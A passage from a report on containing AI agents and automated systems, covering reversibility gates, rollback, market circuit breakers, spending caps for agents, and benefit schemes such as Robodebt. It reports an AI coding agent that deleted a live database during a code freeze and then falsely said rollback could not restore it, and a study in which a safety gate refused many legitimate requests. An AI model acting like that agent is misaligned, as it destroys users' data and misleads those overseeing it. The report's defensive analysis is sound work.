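The software blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to make two changes. One has an exact inverse that scores 1, and the other can be cancelled for a fee, which lowers its score to 0.75. The pair scores 0.75, so the software blocks it.

The researchers tried six fairly small AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but the two stronger ones did worse there. In the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. With that model, the software blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods, which is a normal customer service request.

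Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test on airline tasks, the researchers deleted every rule except those for exact inverses. The airline had none, so the software refused almost every change. The gain was 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Refusing changes may raise a weak agent's score simply because many of its changes are bad. The task score also doesn't measure prevented harm, so some refusals could in principle be useful even when the score is low.

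A payables agent's job is to send payments, and few of them can be reversed. Irreversibility is therefore a poor reason to refuse a payment, but it does justify checking the payment against separate evidence.

### A deleted database

An agent can also destroy data without any attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the live database, although he had repeatedly told it to make no changes during a code freeze. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

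The freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent still had delete access to the data, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent followed it. A hard gate would have removed that access or made the database reject the command.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. A company should therefore practise restoring its data before anything goes wrong, rather than rely on the agent that made the mistake to say whether the data can be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

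### Staging, delay, compensation and rollback

Masad's remedy is a form of staging, in which an agent works on a copy or a draft and a separate step makes the result real. In the invoice chain, the approving agent could write the day's payments into a batch that it cannot send. A program would compare every account and the total with the company's records, and then release the batch. Staging shows the checker the whole action at once, which matters when each part looks acceptable and the sum does not, as with Citigroup's basket. The program has to release exactly the version it checked, because the check proves little if an agent can still edit the batch afterwards.

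Delayed execution leaves time to cancel. Citigroup's trading software split the order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. It had accepted orders for $189 billion but had sold less than 1% of that when the trader cancelled. Knight's router had no comparable delay. But a delay helps only if someone checks for errors during it. Citigroup's monitoring staff did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader discovered the error because a separate risk system showed that the desk was $800 million short, and rapidly getting shorter, when it should have been more than $1 billion long.

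A compensating action makes up for a mistake without restoring the earlier state. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed this for databases in 1987, under the name "sagas". A saga divides a long process into steps, each paired with a compensating step, and if the process fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Kang and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a recent system that prepares compensating steps for AI agents when it builds a workflow. For example, an agent that has ordered boxes and booked a lorry could cancel the lorry and then the boxes, and the company would lose only the cancellation fees.

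Compensation can be very expensive when nobody has limited the cost beforehand. Knight could offset each unwanted trade with an opposite one, but it had to trade at market prices, so it lost $460 million. Compensation can also depend on the other party's consent, which a supplier who was paid twice will probably give but a criminal won't.

Ro and colleagues' Sherlock uses rollback to avoid waiting for checks. While a checker examines one node's output, the next nodes start working from it. If the output fails, Sherlock discards their work and returns to the last verified result. This cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check. Rollback works here because the discarded results are only text inside the system. If the next node sends a payment, the money may have gone before the checker finishes, so the system has to wait for any pending checks before it passes the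 commit point.

Rollback can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy, which erased both edits. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit, and when both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also deleted the new row. A test that only compares the database before and after would show a perfect recovery despite that loss.

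None of these methods can recall a disclosure. Staging and delay can hold a message until somebody has checked it, but they don't help once the recipient has read it. Compensation sometimes limits the damage. A company that leaks a password can replace it, although an intruder may already have used the old one. The company can't do the same for a customer's medical diagnosis or a price that a supplier offered in confidence. Rollback can remove the message from the company's own records, but the recipient still has the information.

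## Circuit breakers and limits on the volume of actions

A gate that tests one payment at a time can approve 200 bad payments in a row. Suppose an intruder changes the bank accounts of 200 suppliers in the invented company's records, and the gate at J3 compares each payment with those records. Every account matches and every amount is normal. Only the number of account changes is unusual, because the company usually records two or three a day.

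A circuit breaker pauses a whole flow of actions when its speed, volume or effect crosses a set limit. It can work even when nobody yet knows which actions are wrong. US stock exchanges adopted their first rules for halting the whole stock market in 1988, according to a filing published by the SEC.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The order that set off the Flash Crash was genuine, so it would have passed a test for typing errors or duplicates. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large stock holdings against a fall in prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.

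*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. According to that report, the company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 5,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 450 in the next. If the volume then rose to 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even if the increase came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth rather than from more people who wanted to buy and hold.

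During the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had dropped 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the fall but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders.

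At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, automatically paused trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that this pause is meant to keep stop-loss orders from executing in a chain. A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, so each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

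Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses with a coordinated reopening, which gives buyers time to return. The timing of the recovery supports their recommendation, but we can't tell from a single recovery what the price would have done without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

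The pause also covered only the futures. Many individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The market-wide breaker, which at the time required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, never tripped. A payables team that pauses one agent can leave a similar gap if other agents keep acting on the paused agent's earlier output.

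### Who stops trading, and how it starts again

Several controls now cover different parts of the US stock market:

| Control | What trips it | Who stops trading | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All US stock exchanges | By auction after at least 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20% fall |
| Price band for one stock | The best offer to sell stays at the lower limit, or the best bid at the upper limit, for 15 seconds | The exchange that lists the stock | By auction after a pause of at least five minutes |
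| Overnight price band | Nothing trips automatically | The listing exchange, if it decides a halt is necessary | After the overnight session |
| Kill switch | The firm's own orders, positions or losses look wrong | The firm's staff or software | When the firm decides |

According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the first control's 7% and 13% halts apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. After a 7% halt, trading resumes and stops again only if the total fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall at any hour ends trading for the day. The reopening auction executes the waiting orders at a single price. On two of NYSE's exchanges, if that price would be outside a preset range, software widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

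Regulators added circuit breakers for single stocks soon after the Flash Crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version, which halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. That breaker reacted to trades that had already happened. Its replacement, limit up-limit down (LULD), sets price bands and is designed to prevent trades outside them.

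The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the calculation. The reference price, R, is a stock's average trade price over the previous five minutes. The bands are R ± pR, where p is 5% for most large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for low-priced stocks. If R is $40 and p is 5%, the stock can trade only between $38 and $42. When the lowest offer to sell reaches $38, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if somebody takes the offer or the seller withdraws it in time. Otherwise, trading pauses.

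The countdown prevents many unnecessary pauses. In 2025 the bands produced 97,195 countdowns but 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of countdowns ended without a pause. Pauses rose by 22% from 2024, but the committee that runs the system saw no need to recalibrate the bands for daytime trading.

The main change of 2026 is overnight trading on major US exchanges. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that it was to begin on 6 December and run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Existing overnight venues handled only 0.8% of US trading in the second quarter. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for these hours. The lower band is 20% below the official closing price or the last sale price as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is higher. A stock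 that closed at $50 and last sold for $45 could therefore trade between $36 and $60.

If the listing exchange halts a stock during the overnight session, the stock stays halted until the session ends, when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers. Companies could treat halted agents the same way. If a breaker stops an agent's payments at 2 a.m., the payments can usually wait until someone who knows the suppliers is at work.

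A firm's kill switch covers only that firm's trading. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The switch can't reverse completed trades, so it has to be quick to find and use. Knight Capital's router kept trading for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault.

### Do halts calm a market or hurry it?

According to JD Supra, US exchanges halted all trading on 9 March 2020, and again on 12, 16 and 18 March, as the pandemic spread. Each halt followed a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The index did not fall 13% on any of the four days, although it closed about 12% down on the 16th. A working group of the exchanges later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. This is moderately good evidence, but the exchanges were reviewing their own rules, and we can't observe what would have happened on those days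 without the halts.

Single-stock pauses did worse on 24 August 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, nearly three each on average. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of stocks, and traders normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this reliably when the fund or stocks in its basket were paused or had not yet opened. Some funds reopened at poor prices and were soon paused again.

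Part of the trouble was that the pauses relied on a bad reference price. Under the rules at the time, a stock that opened without a trade could take its first reference price from the midpoint between the bids and offers, which might be far from a realistic price on a chaotic morning. The current rules use the previous day's close instead. A volume limit for agents can also rely on a bad reference point if it compares today's payments with those from an unusual week.

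China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days. It halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on the breaker's first day, 4 January 2016. On 7 January it hit both within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and added to volatility.

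Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. Those who borrowed money to buy shares are in particular danger, because they can't sell during the halt to limit their losses. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) studied this with a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. As MIT Sloan explains, the model let them compare the same market with and without a breaker, which is impossible with a real market. With the breaker, prices were generally lower. As the market neared the threshold, trading surged and volatility rose sharply, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of market data supported these predictions.

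Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found the opposite effect, with trading slowing and volatility falling as prices neared the threshold. Prices also partly recovered after falls. This held whether or not the exchange had disclosed the limit. The two results may both be right, because some breakers give traders more reason to hurry than others. In China, the threshold for a 15-minute halt was only two percentage points from the threshold for closing the market until the next day, while the first two US thresholds are six points apart. A brief pause in one stock also traps its owners for much less time than a market closure does.

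*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests tying the halt to volatility instead of a price level, which weakened the magnet effect in its model. A similar effect can occur in accounts payable. If departments hear that this month's payment budget is nearly used up, each has a reason to submit its invoices today. A limit on the rate of payments gives them less reason to rush than a fixed monthly total, because capacity returns within hours.

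A circuit breaker can trip often in a volatile year. South Korea's exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when an index falls 8% or 15%, then holds a 10-minute auction, and it closes for the day when the fall reaches 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The fall must last more than a minute, so one stray price can't cause a halt. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the exchange tripped a breaker on 6 November for the tenth time in 2026.

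Korea also has a milder control, the sidecar, which temporarily restricts trading by programs. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counts 43 sidecars on the main index by late July and reports complaints that stocks often kept falling until the full breaker tripped. But the full breaker had tripped ten times by November, so most of those sidecars can't have led to one. Neither count shows how far prices would have fallen without these controls.

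### The software circuit breaker

Programmers borrowed the term for a control on calls between systems, which Michael Nygard popularised in his 2007 book *Release It!*. This kind of breaker has three states, named after those of an electrical circuit, where current flows only when the circuit is closed.

Suppose the payment tool calls a bank's server. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. After, say, five failures in a minute, it opens and rejects every call immediately, so the tool doesn't waste time waiting or flood a struggling server with repeated attempts. After another minute, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one call through as a trial. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes; otherwise it opens again for another minute.

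This design protects a chain from broken connections but not from wrong actions. When the tool sends $4,800 to a criminal, the bank's server reports success, so the breaker stays closed. To catch such errors, the company has to count other events, such as payments that suppliers dispute or requests to pay accounts it has never used.

The half-open state needs a change as well. A trial call is normally harmless, but a trial payment sends real money. A person should therefore choose a few held payments, compare them with the source evidence and release only those. If they are correct, the company can raise the limit in steps. Elapsed time is a poor reason to close this breaker, because an intruder or a faulty agent may still be there a minute later.

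### Limits for AI agents

A spending cap is the simplest limit for an agent. If S is the sum already sent or waiting to go out in the past hour and B is the cap, the payment tool accepts a new payment of a dollars only if

S + a ≤ B.

At $4,800 an invoice, the invented company pays about $28,600 in an average working hour. Suppose a faulty agent starts sending 30 payments a minute. If staff need five minutes to notice and stop it, it will have sent 150 payments worth $720,000. An hourly cap of $100,000, about three and a half times the normal flow, would stop it after 20 payments, or 40 seconds.

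Some harmful actions cost almost nothing, so a company also needs limits on the number of emails, deletions or record changes. But an agent limited to 20 emails per calendar hour can send 20 at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00. A rolling window, which always counts the last 60 minutes, prevents this.

If several agents share the $100,000 cap through one counter, the counter has to reserve the money before each payment goes out. Otherwise, two agents could both read that $96,000 has been spent, each send $4,000, and bring the total to $104,000. If an agent can start helper agents, their actions should count towards its limit, or it could get round the limit by starting more of them. The cap should also cover every tool the agent can pay with, because an agent capped only on bank transfers could keep spending by company card.

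A company also needs a stop command that works without the agents' cooperation, unlike the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored. The command should withdraw the agents' access to the payment tool, cancel pending payments, and stop any scheduled jobs that would restart the agents. The company should test the command in a drill, measuring the time from the command to the last action and counting the actions that got through. Staff need to know who may give the command at night or during a holiday.

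The drill should include the restart. A day's pause leaves the company with about 48 waiting payments, and if software releases them all at once, it may send the ones the pause was meant to stop. During a market-wide halt, NYSE lets traders cancel or change their waiting orders. Payables staff need the same chance to withdraw bad payments before payments resume.

### A cap on payments to changed accounts

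About 50 of the invented company's 1,000 monthly invoices show a changed bank account. With 21 working days in a month, that is an average, λ, of about 2.4 a day. If the changes arrive independently, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, gives the chance of more than six in one day:

P(X > 6) = 1 − (e^−λ · λ⁰/0! + … + e^−λ · λ⁶/6!) ≈ 1.1%.

The company could therefore allow six payments a day to newly changed accounts. The seventh request trips the breaker, which holds all further payments to changed accounts while other payments continue. A clerk then phones the suppliers on numbers from old contracts. Ordinary business would trip the breaker about once in 90 working days, and more often in practice, because changes can come in clusters, for example when two banks merge and many suppliers get new account numbers.

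Without the cap, the intruder who changed 200 accounts could collect $960,000 if each supplier had one $4,800 invoice due. The cap limits the loss to $28,800 before the breaker trips. But if the breaker resets itself every midnight, the intruder can collect that amount again each day, or about $605,000 in a month, so a person should have to reset it.

An intruder who knows the limit can also make six payments a day without tripping it. A second cap of 20 payments a week would stop the intruder on the fourth day, and ordinary business would exceed it in only about 1% of weeks.

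The caps limit the damage when the check on every changed account fails, perhaps because the intruder has altered the records it uses. They don't replace that check, which was worth about $299 per invoice in the earlier example. They also don't stop the ordinary frauds in that example. The company receives five a month, and a check that catches 75% of them misses one or two, far too few to trip either cap.

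### Errors at a normal pace

A breaker that measures change against recent activity can miss a large error that grows slowly. The reference price for a stock's bands moves with the stock. If a large company's shares fell by 1% a minute, with trades spread evenly, the price would stay within 4% of the reference price and never reach the 5% band, although the shares would lose 45% in an hour. The market-wide halt uses a fixed starting point, the previous day's close, so a slow fall in the whole index would still trip it. Agent limits that adjust to last week's volume have the same weakness as the bands, so adding a fixed ceiling helps.

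But even a fixed ceiling can't catch an error that leaves the volume unchanged. A benefits agency can send wrongful debt notices at the same rate every week for years. If the reading software in the invoice chain starts adding 1% to every amount, perhaps by misreading a discount, the company still pays its usual 1,000 invoices a month to the usual suppliers. The payments are too high by an average of only $48, and the matching software accepts them because the purchase orders allow some variation. The company loses $48,000 a month, and nobody will find out until someone compares a few payments with the original invoices.

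## Benefit systems that treated a data mismatch as proof

Benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and the UK issued wrongful debts, fraud findings and suspensions at the pace they had planned. In each case, software found a mismatch between two sets of records. A mismatch is often a good reason to investigate a claim, but the agencies acted on it without investigating.

| | Australia: Robodebt | Michigan: MiDAS | UK: child benefit |
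|---|---|---|---|
| What the first system produced | A gap between a person's yearly pay in tax records and the pay they had declared | A discrepancy in an unemployment claim | A flight out of the UK with no matching flight back |
| What the next stage took it to mean | Undeclared income, and so a debt | Deliberate fraud | The claimant had moved abroad |
| Which check the agency removed | An officer's review, with pay records from the employer if needed | An official's judgement of the case | A search for current UK employment |
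| What happened without a reply | The agency calculated a debt from averaged income | The software made a finding of fraud | The agency ended the payments it had already suspended |

### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Australians on income support declared their earnings every fortnight to the Department of Human Services, and the law tied each payment to what they had actually earned in that fortnight. Employers gave the tax office only a total for the year, or for some other period. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces an account of the older procedure from the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest gaps and the most likely overpayments.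 An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the gap, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these steps.

Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It kept the comparison but no longer required the officer's review. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department now spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year, compared the result with what the person had declared, and invited them to explain any difference. If they couldn't, it demanded the money back.

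Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses the job. They claim benefit for the next 13 fortnights and correctly declare that they earned nothing. The software spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in total.

To see what debt follows, take an invented benefit that pays A$600 a fortnight. It lets people earn A$100 and then falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. With an income of A$1,000, the person would have been entitled to only

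600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150.

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435.

Suppose a second person earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims the same benefit from January to June, and declares no income. This person does owe A$5,850. Both people have the same annual pay and made the same declarations, so comparing the two databases cannot distinguish them. Someone could do so in a minute by checking their payslips.

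Robodebt's software had some rules for people with varied circumstances, and it often averaged pay over a period the employer had named instead of the full year. But that period could be much longer than the time the person had worked. When people logged on to reply, the website showed them the employer's name and the total pay and asked whether these were right. Many confirmed a correct total without any warning that the software would then spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing.

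### What the department did with silence

The department moved the work of finding payslips from its officers to the people it suspected. Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of the first letters because it wanted people to reply online.

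Many people never replied. The department wrote to former recipients at the addresses it still held, or through online accounts that they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, concludes that the department could therefore have expected about 60% of its reviews to produce averaged and probably inaccurate debts. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

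Debt recovery was also partly automatic. People still on benefits had 28 days to agree a repayment plan before the department began to withhold part of their payments. The department could use debt collectors to pursue former recipients, or order the tax office and banks to hand over money. Software generated the vast majority of these orders. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. A whistleblower reported that staff could not check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied, so even an officer who spotted a mistake might have been unable to correct it.

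The department had once reviewed 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 it sent out that many letters a week. It planned to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, about 14 times as many per year as before. The old reviews had already taken the most promising files, so the rest probably contained a smaller share of real debts (q in the value formula) and less money in each (L). The savings forecast still assumed that hundreds of thousands of the discrepancies were real debts.

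### How long it took to stop

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, had opened an inquiry. That April, the Ombudsman reported that the system had technical problems but raised accurate debts based on the available information. This was true in the narrow sense that A$5,850 is the correct result of averaging A$26,000 over a year. But a check that starts from the averaged figure repeats the error, and the Ombudsman had relied on the departments to explain why averaging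 was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It cleared four other people.

The scheme therefore ran for almost three more years, despite tribunal rulings in individual cases against averaging. Most of its reviews date from this period; the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards.

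Two court cases in 2019 forced the government to seek advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who confirmed that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. It settled the second case, Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts worth A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

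Some estimates of the number of victims exceed 381,000, presumably in part because many people never paid the debts that the government cancelled. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number at more than 500,000. Refunds also didn't undo all the harm. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the department had raised debts against them.

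### When a discrepancy becomes a fraud label

Michigan's unemployment agency treated discrepancies as proof of dishonest intent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency's $47 million computer system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. MiDAS also reviewed six years of old claims.

Claimants in a related federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, said that when the software found a discrepancy, the agency sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they didn't, the software concluded that they had lied. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. But an employer and a former employee can give different dates for the last day of work without either of them lying, and neither database records what the claimant intended.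 Somebody has to judge intent from the circumstances, and MiDAS often made a fraud finding without anyone doing so.

The system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. InsuranceNewsNet applies that rate only to findings that no human had reviewed, and adds that the state had so far confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. InsuranceNewsNet's account of the rate fits those totals better, since 93% of 50,000 would be 46,500, although the state had not finished its review.

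Appeal results support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so the share of all fraud findings that were correct was probably higher than 8%. But many innocent people couldn't appeal in time because the agency had not properly told them of the accusation.

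The agency settled one federal lawsuit in early 2017. A class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, concerned people whose wages, tax refunds and other assets the state had seized (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). Michigan's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019 but limited who could take part, and in 2022 it allowed the claimants to seek damages from the state. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the claimants sued (State of Michigan, *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). It covers about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), which averages roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

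A fraud label does further harm when other offices reuse it. The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit cheats, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The administration also kept a shared list of possible fraud cases, known as FSV, that named about 270,000 people. An entry might record only a suspicion, but staff who dealt with other taxes and benefits could see the name without knowing how weak the grounds were. In 2022 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the administration €3.7 million over the list and found that people could lose access to a payment plan or debt relief because they were on it. Correcting the childcare decision would not have been enough to help them, because the label had already been used in other decisions.

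### The UK suspensions of 2025

In August 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using airline records to find parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) details what went wrong. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched child benefit records against passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have left the UK for at least 12 weeks. HMRC immediately suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

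Both departments knew that the data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* describes a mother recorded as being on a flight she had not checked in for, because she was in hospital with sepsis. The data also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came back by ferry appeared never to have returned. So did a parent who flew from Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin.

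In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had first searched the payroll tax system, PAYE, for signs that the person still worked in the UK. HMRC dropped this initial check for the first rollout. In an answer to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister gave streamlining as the reason. HMRC told the auditors that the experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and that it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Operational and policy staff agreed the change at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment.

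The Home Office also searched a longer period in the rollout, looking for absences in five years of data instead of the previous 12 months, as it had in the pilot. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. Some of the resulting matches were for absences before the child was born. HMRC had also not tested the 14-page form, with 73 questions, that travellers to most European countries received.

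HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 38% were ineligible. Another 59%, or 14,156 people, had turned out to be eligible or had got their payments back after a PAYE check, and the remaining cases were still open.

The missing PAYE check was only part of the problem, although the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* attributes much higher levels of wrongful suspension to it. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check that autumn, the check cleared 5,327 people, about 38% of the 14,156. The other 8,829 had to show their eligibility in some other way, so an early PAYE check would probably not have prevented their suspension. Even in the pilot, with the full check in place, HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people, of whom 1,411 were eligible. HMRC could have avoided nearly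 all of these wrongful suspensions by asking for an explanation before it stopped the money.

The errors also took time to show. Claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC's performance figures covered ineligible claims and money saved, but not the effect on eligible families. HMRC opened more than 17,000 of the cases in the four weeks from 29 September, while calls from claimants rose from about 1,100 a week to 2,800. It stopped opening new cases at the end of October. If it had kept to the few hundred cases a week it started with, the same mistakes would have reached far fewer people before the first complaints arrived.

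HMRC says that staff, rather than an automated system, decided each of these suspensions. Their involvement didn't protect claimants, because they suspended payments without seeing a PAYE result. Health insurers' reviewers have faced similar criticism for approving a computer's recommendation without examining the case.

### A reason to ask and a reason to act

A signal is information that makes a problem likely enough to justify an inquiry, whereas evidence has to justify the action itself. The same data mismatch can be a good signal and very poor evidence.

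Let p be the share of flagged people who really received too much. An inquiry costs c and recovers G from each of them. If the agency acts without an inquiry, it still recovers G from those people, but it does harm H to each person it wrongly accuses. Assuming that inquiries reach the right answer, the average values per flagged person are

inquire first: p·G − c

act at once: p·G − (1 − p)·H.

An inquiry is worth making if p, the share of flagged people who owe money, is greater than c/G, where c is the cost of an inquiry and G is the value of a real overpayment. Acting without one is better only if (1 − p)·H is less than c, where H is the harm done by a wrongful debt. This means p must be greater than 1 − c/H. If an inquiry costs $50, a real overpayment is worth $1,000 and a wrongful debt does $4,000 of harm, the agency should inquire when between 5% and 98.75% of flagged people owe money.

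The UK travel data fell well between such limits. HMRC found that 38% of the people it had flagged were ineligible, and it estimates savings of £60 million from the first rollout, so the data were worth using. Delay would have cost little. Four weeks of child benefit for one child come to about £108 at 2026–27 rates. If each of the 9,010 ineligible claimants had one child, waiting four weeks would have cost HMRC about £1 million, some of which it could have recovered later.

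Witnesses accepted that data matching had a legitimate role in checking income in Australia, according to a 2022 Senate committee text reposted by barnoldlaw (2022). Under the older procedure, a mismatch prompted an officer to look for pay records, but Robodebt treated the mismatch itself as evidence of a debt.

A failure to reply is weaker evidence of debt than it seems. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 flagged people, of whom 400 owe money. If 60% of those who owe money and 60% of those who don't fail to reply, 240 of the 600 silent people owe money. That is 40%, the same share as in the whole flagged group, so the agency has learned nothing from the silence. Silence is evidence of debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't. Suppose 90% of those who owe money fail to reply, compared with 40% of the others. Then 360 of the 600 silent people owe money,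 but an agency that treats silence as proof of debt will still wrongly charge the other 240.

Treating a failure to reply as confirmation can also make a bad system look accurate. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, and its published outcomes have no separate category for them, so the "confirmed ineligible" presumably include them. In the pilot, HMRC classed 61% of enquiries as ineligible and took the high rate as support for suspending payments immediately. Some of those people may simply have missed a letter. To measure the true rate, HMRC would need to trace a sample of the people who never replied and find out where they live.

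When a letter goes unanswered, an agency can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the person. Australian officers, for example, had the power to ask employers. An agency should also consider what each record can prove. Recent UK wages are good evidence that a parent still lives in the UK, but a lack of wages is poor evidence that they have left. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* points out that the PAYE check doesn't cover people who are self-employed or on benefits. An agency can therefore safely use the check to clear someone, but not to establish that a claim is false.

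### Were these failures of law rather than design?

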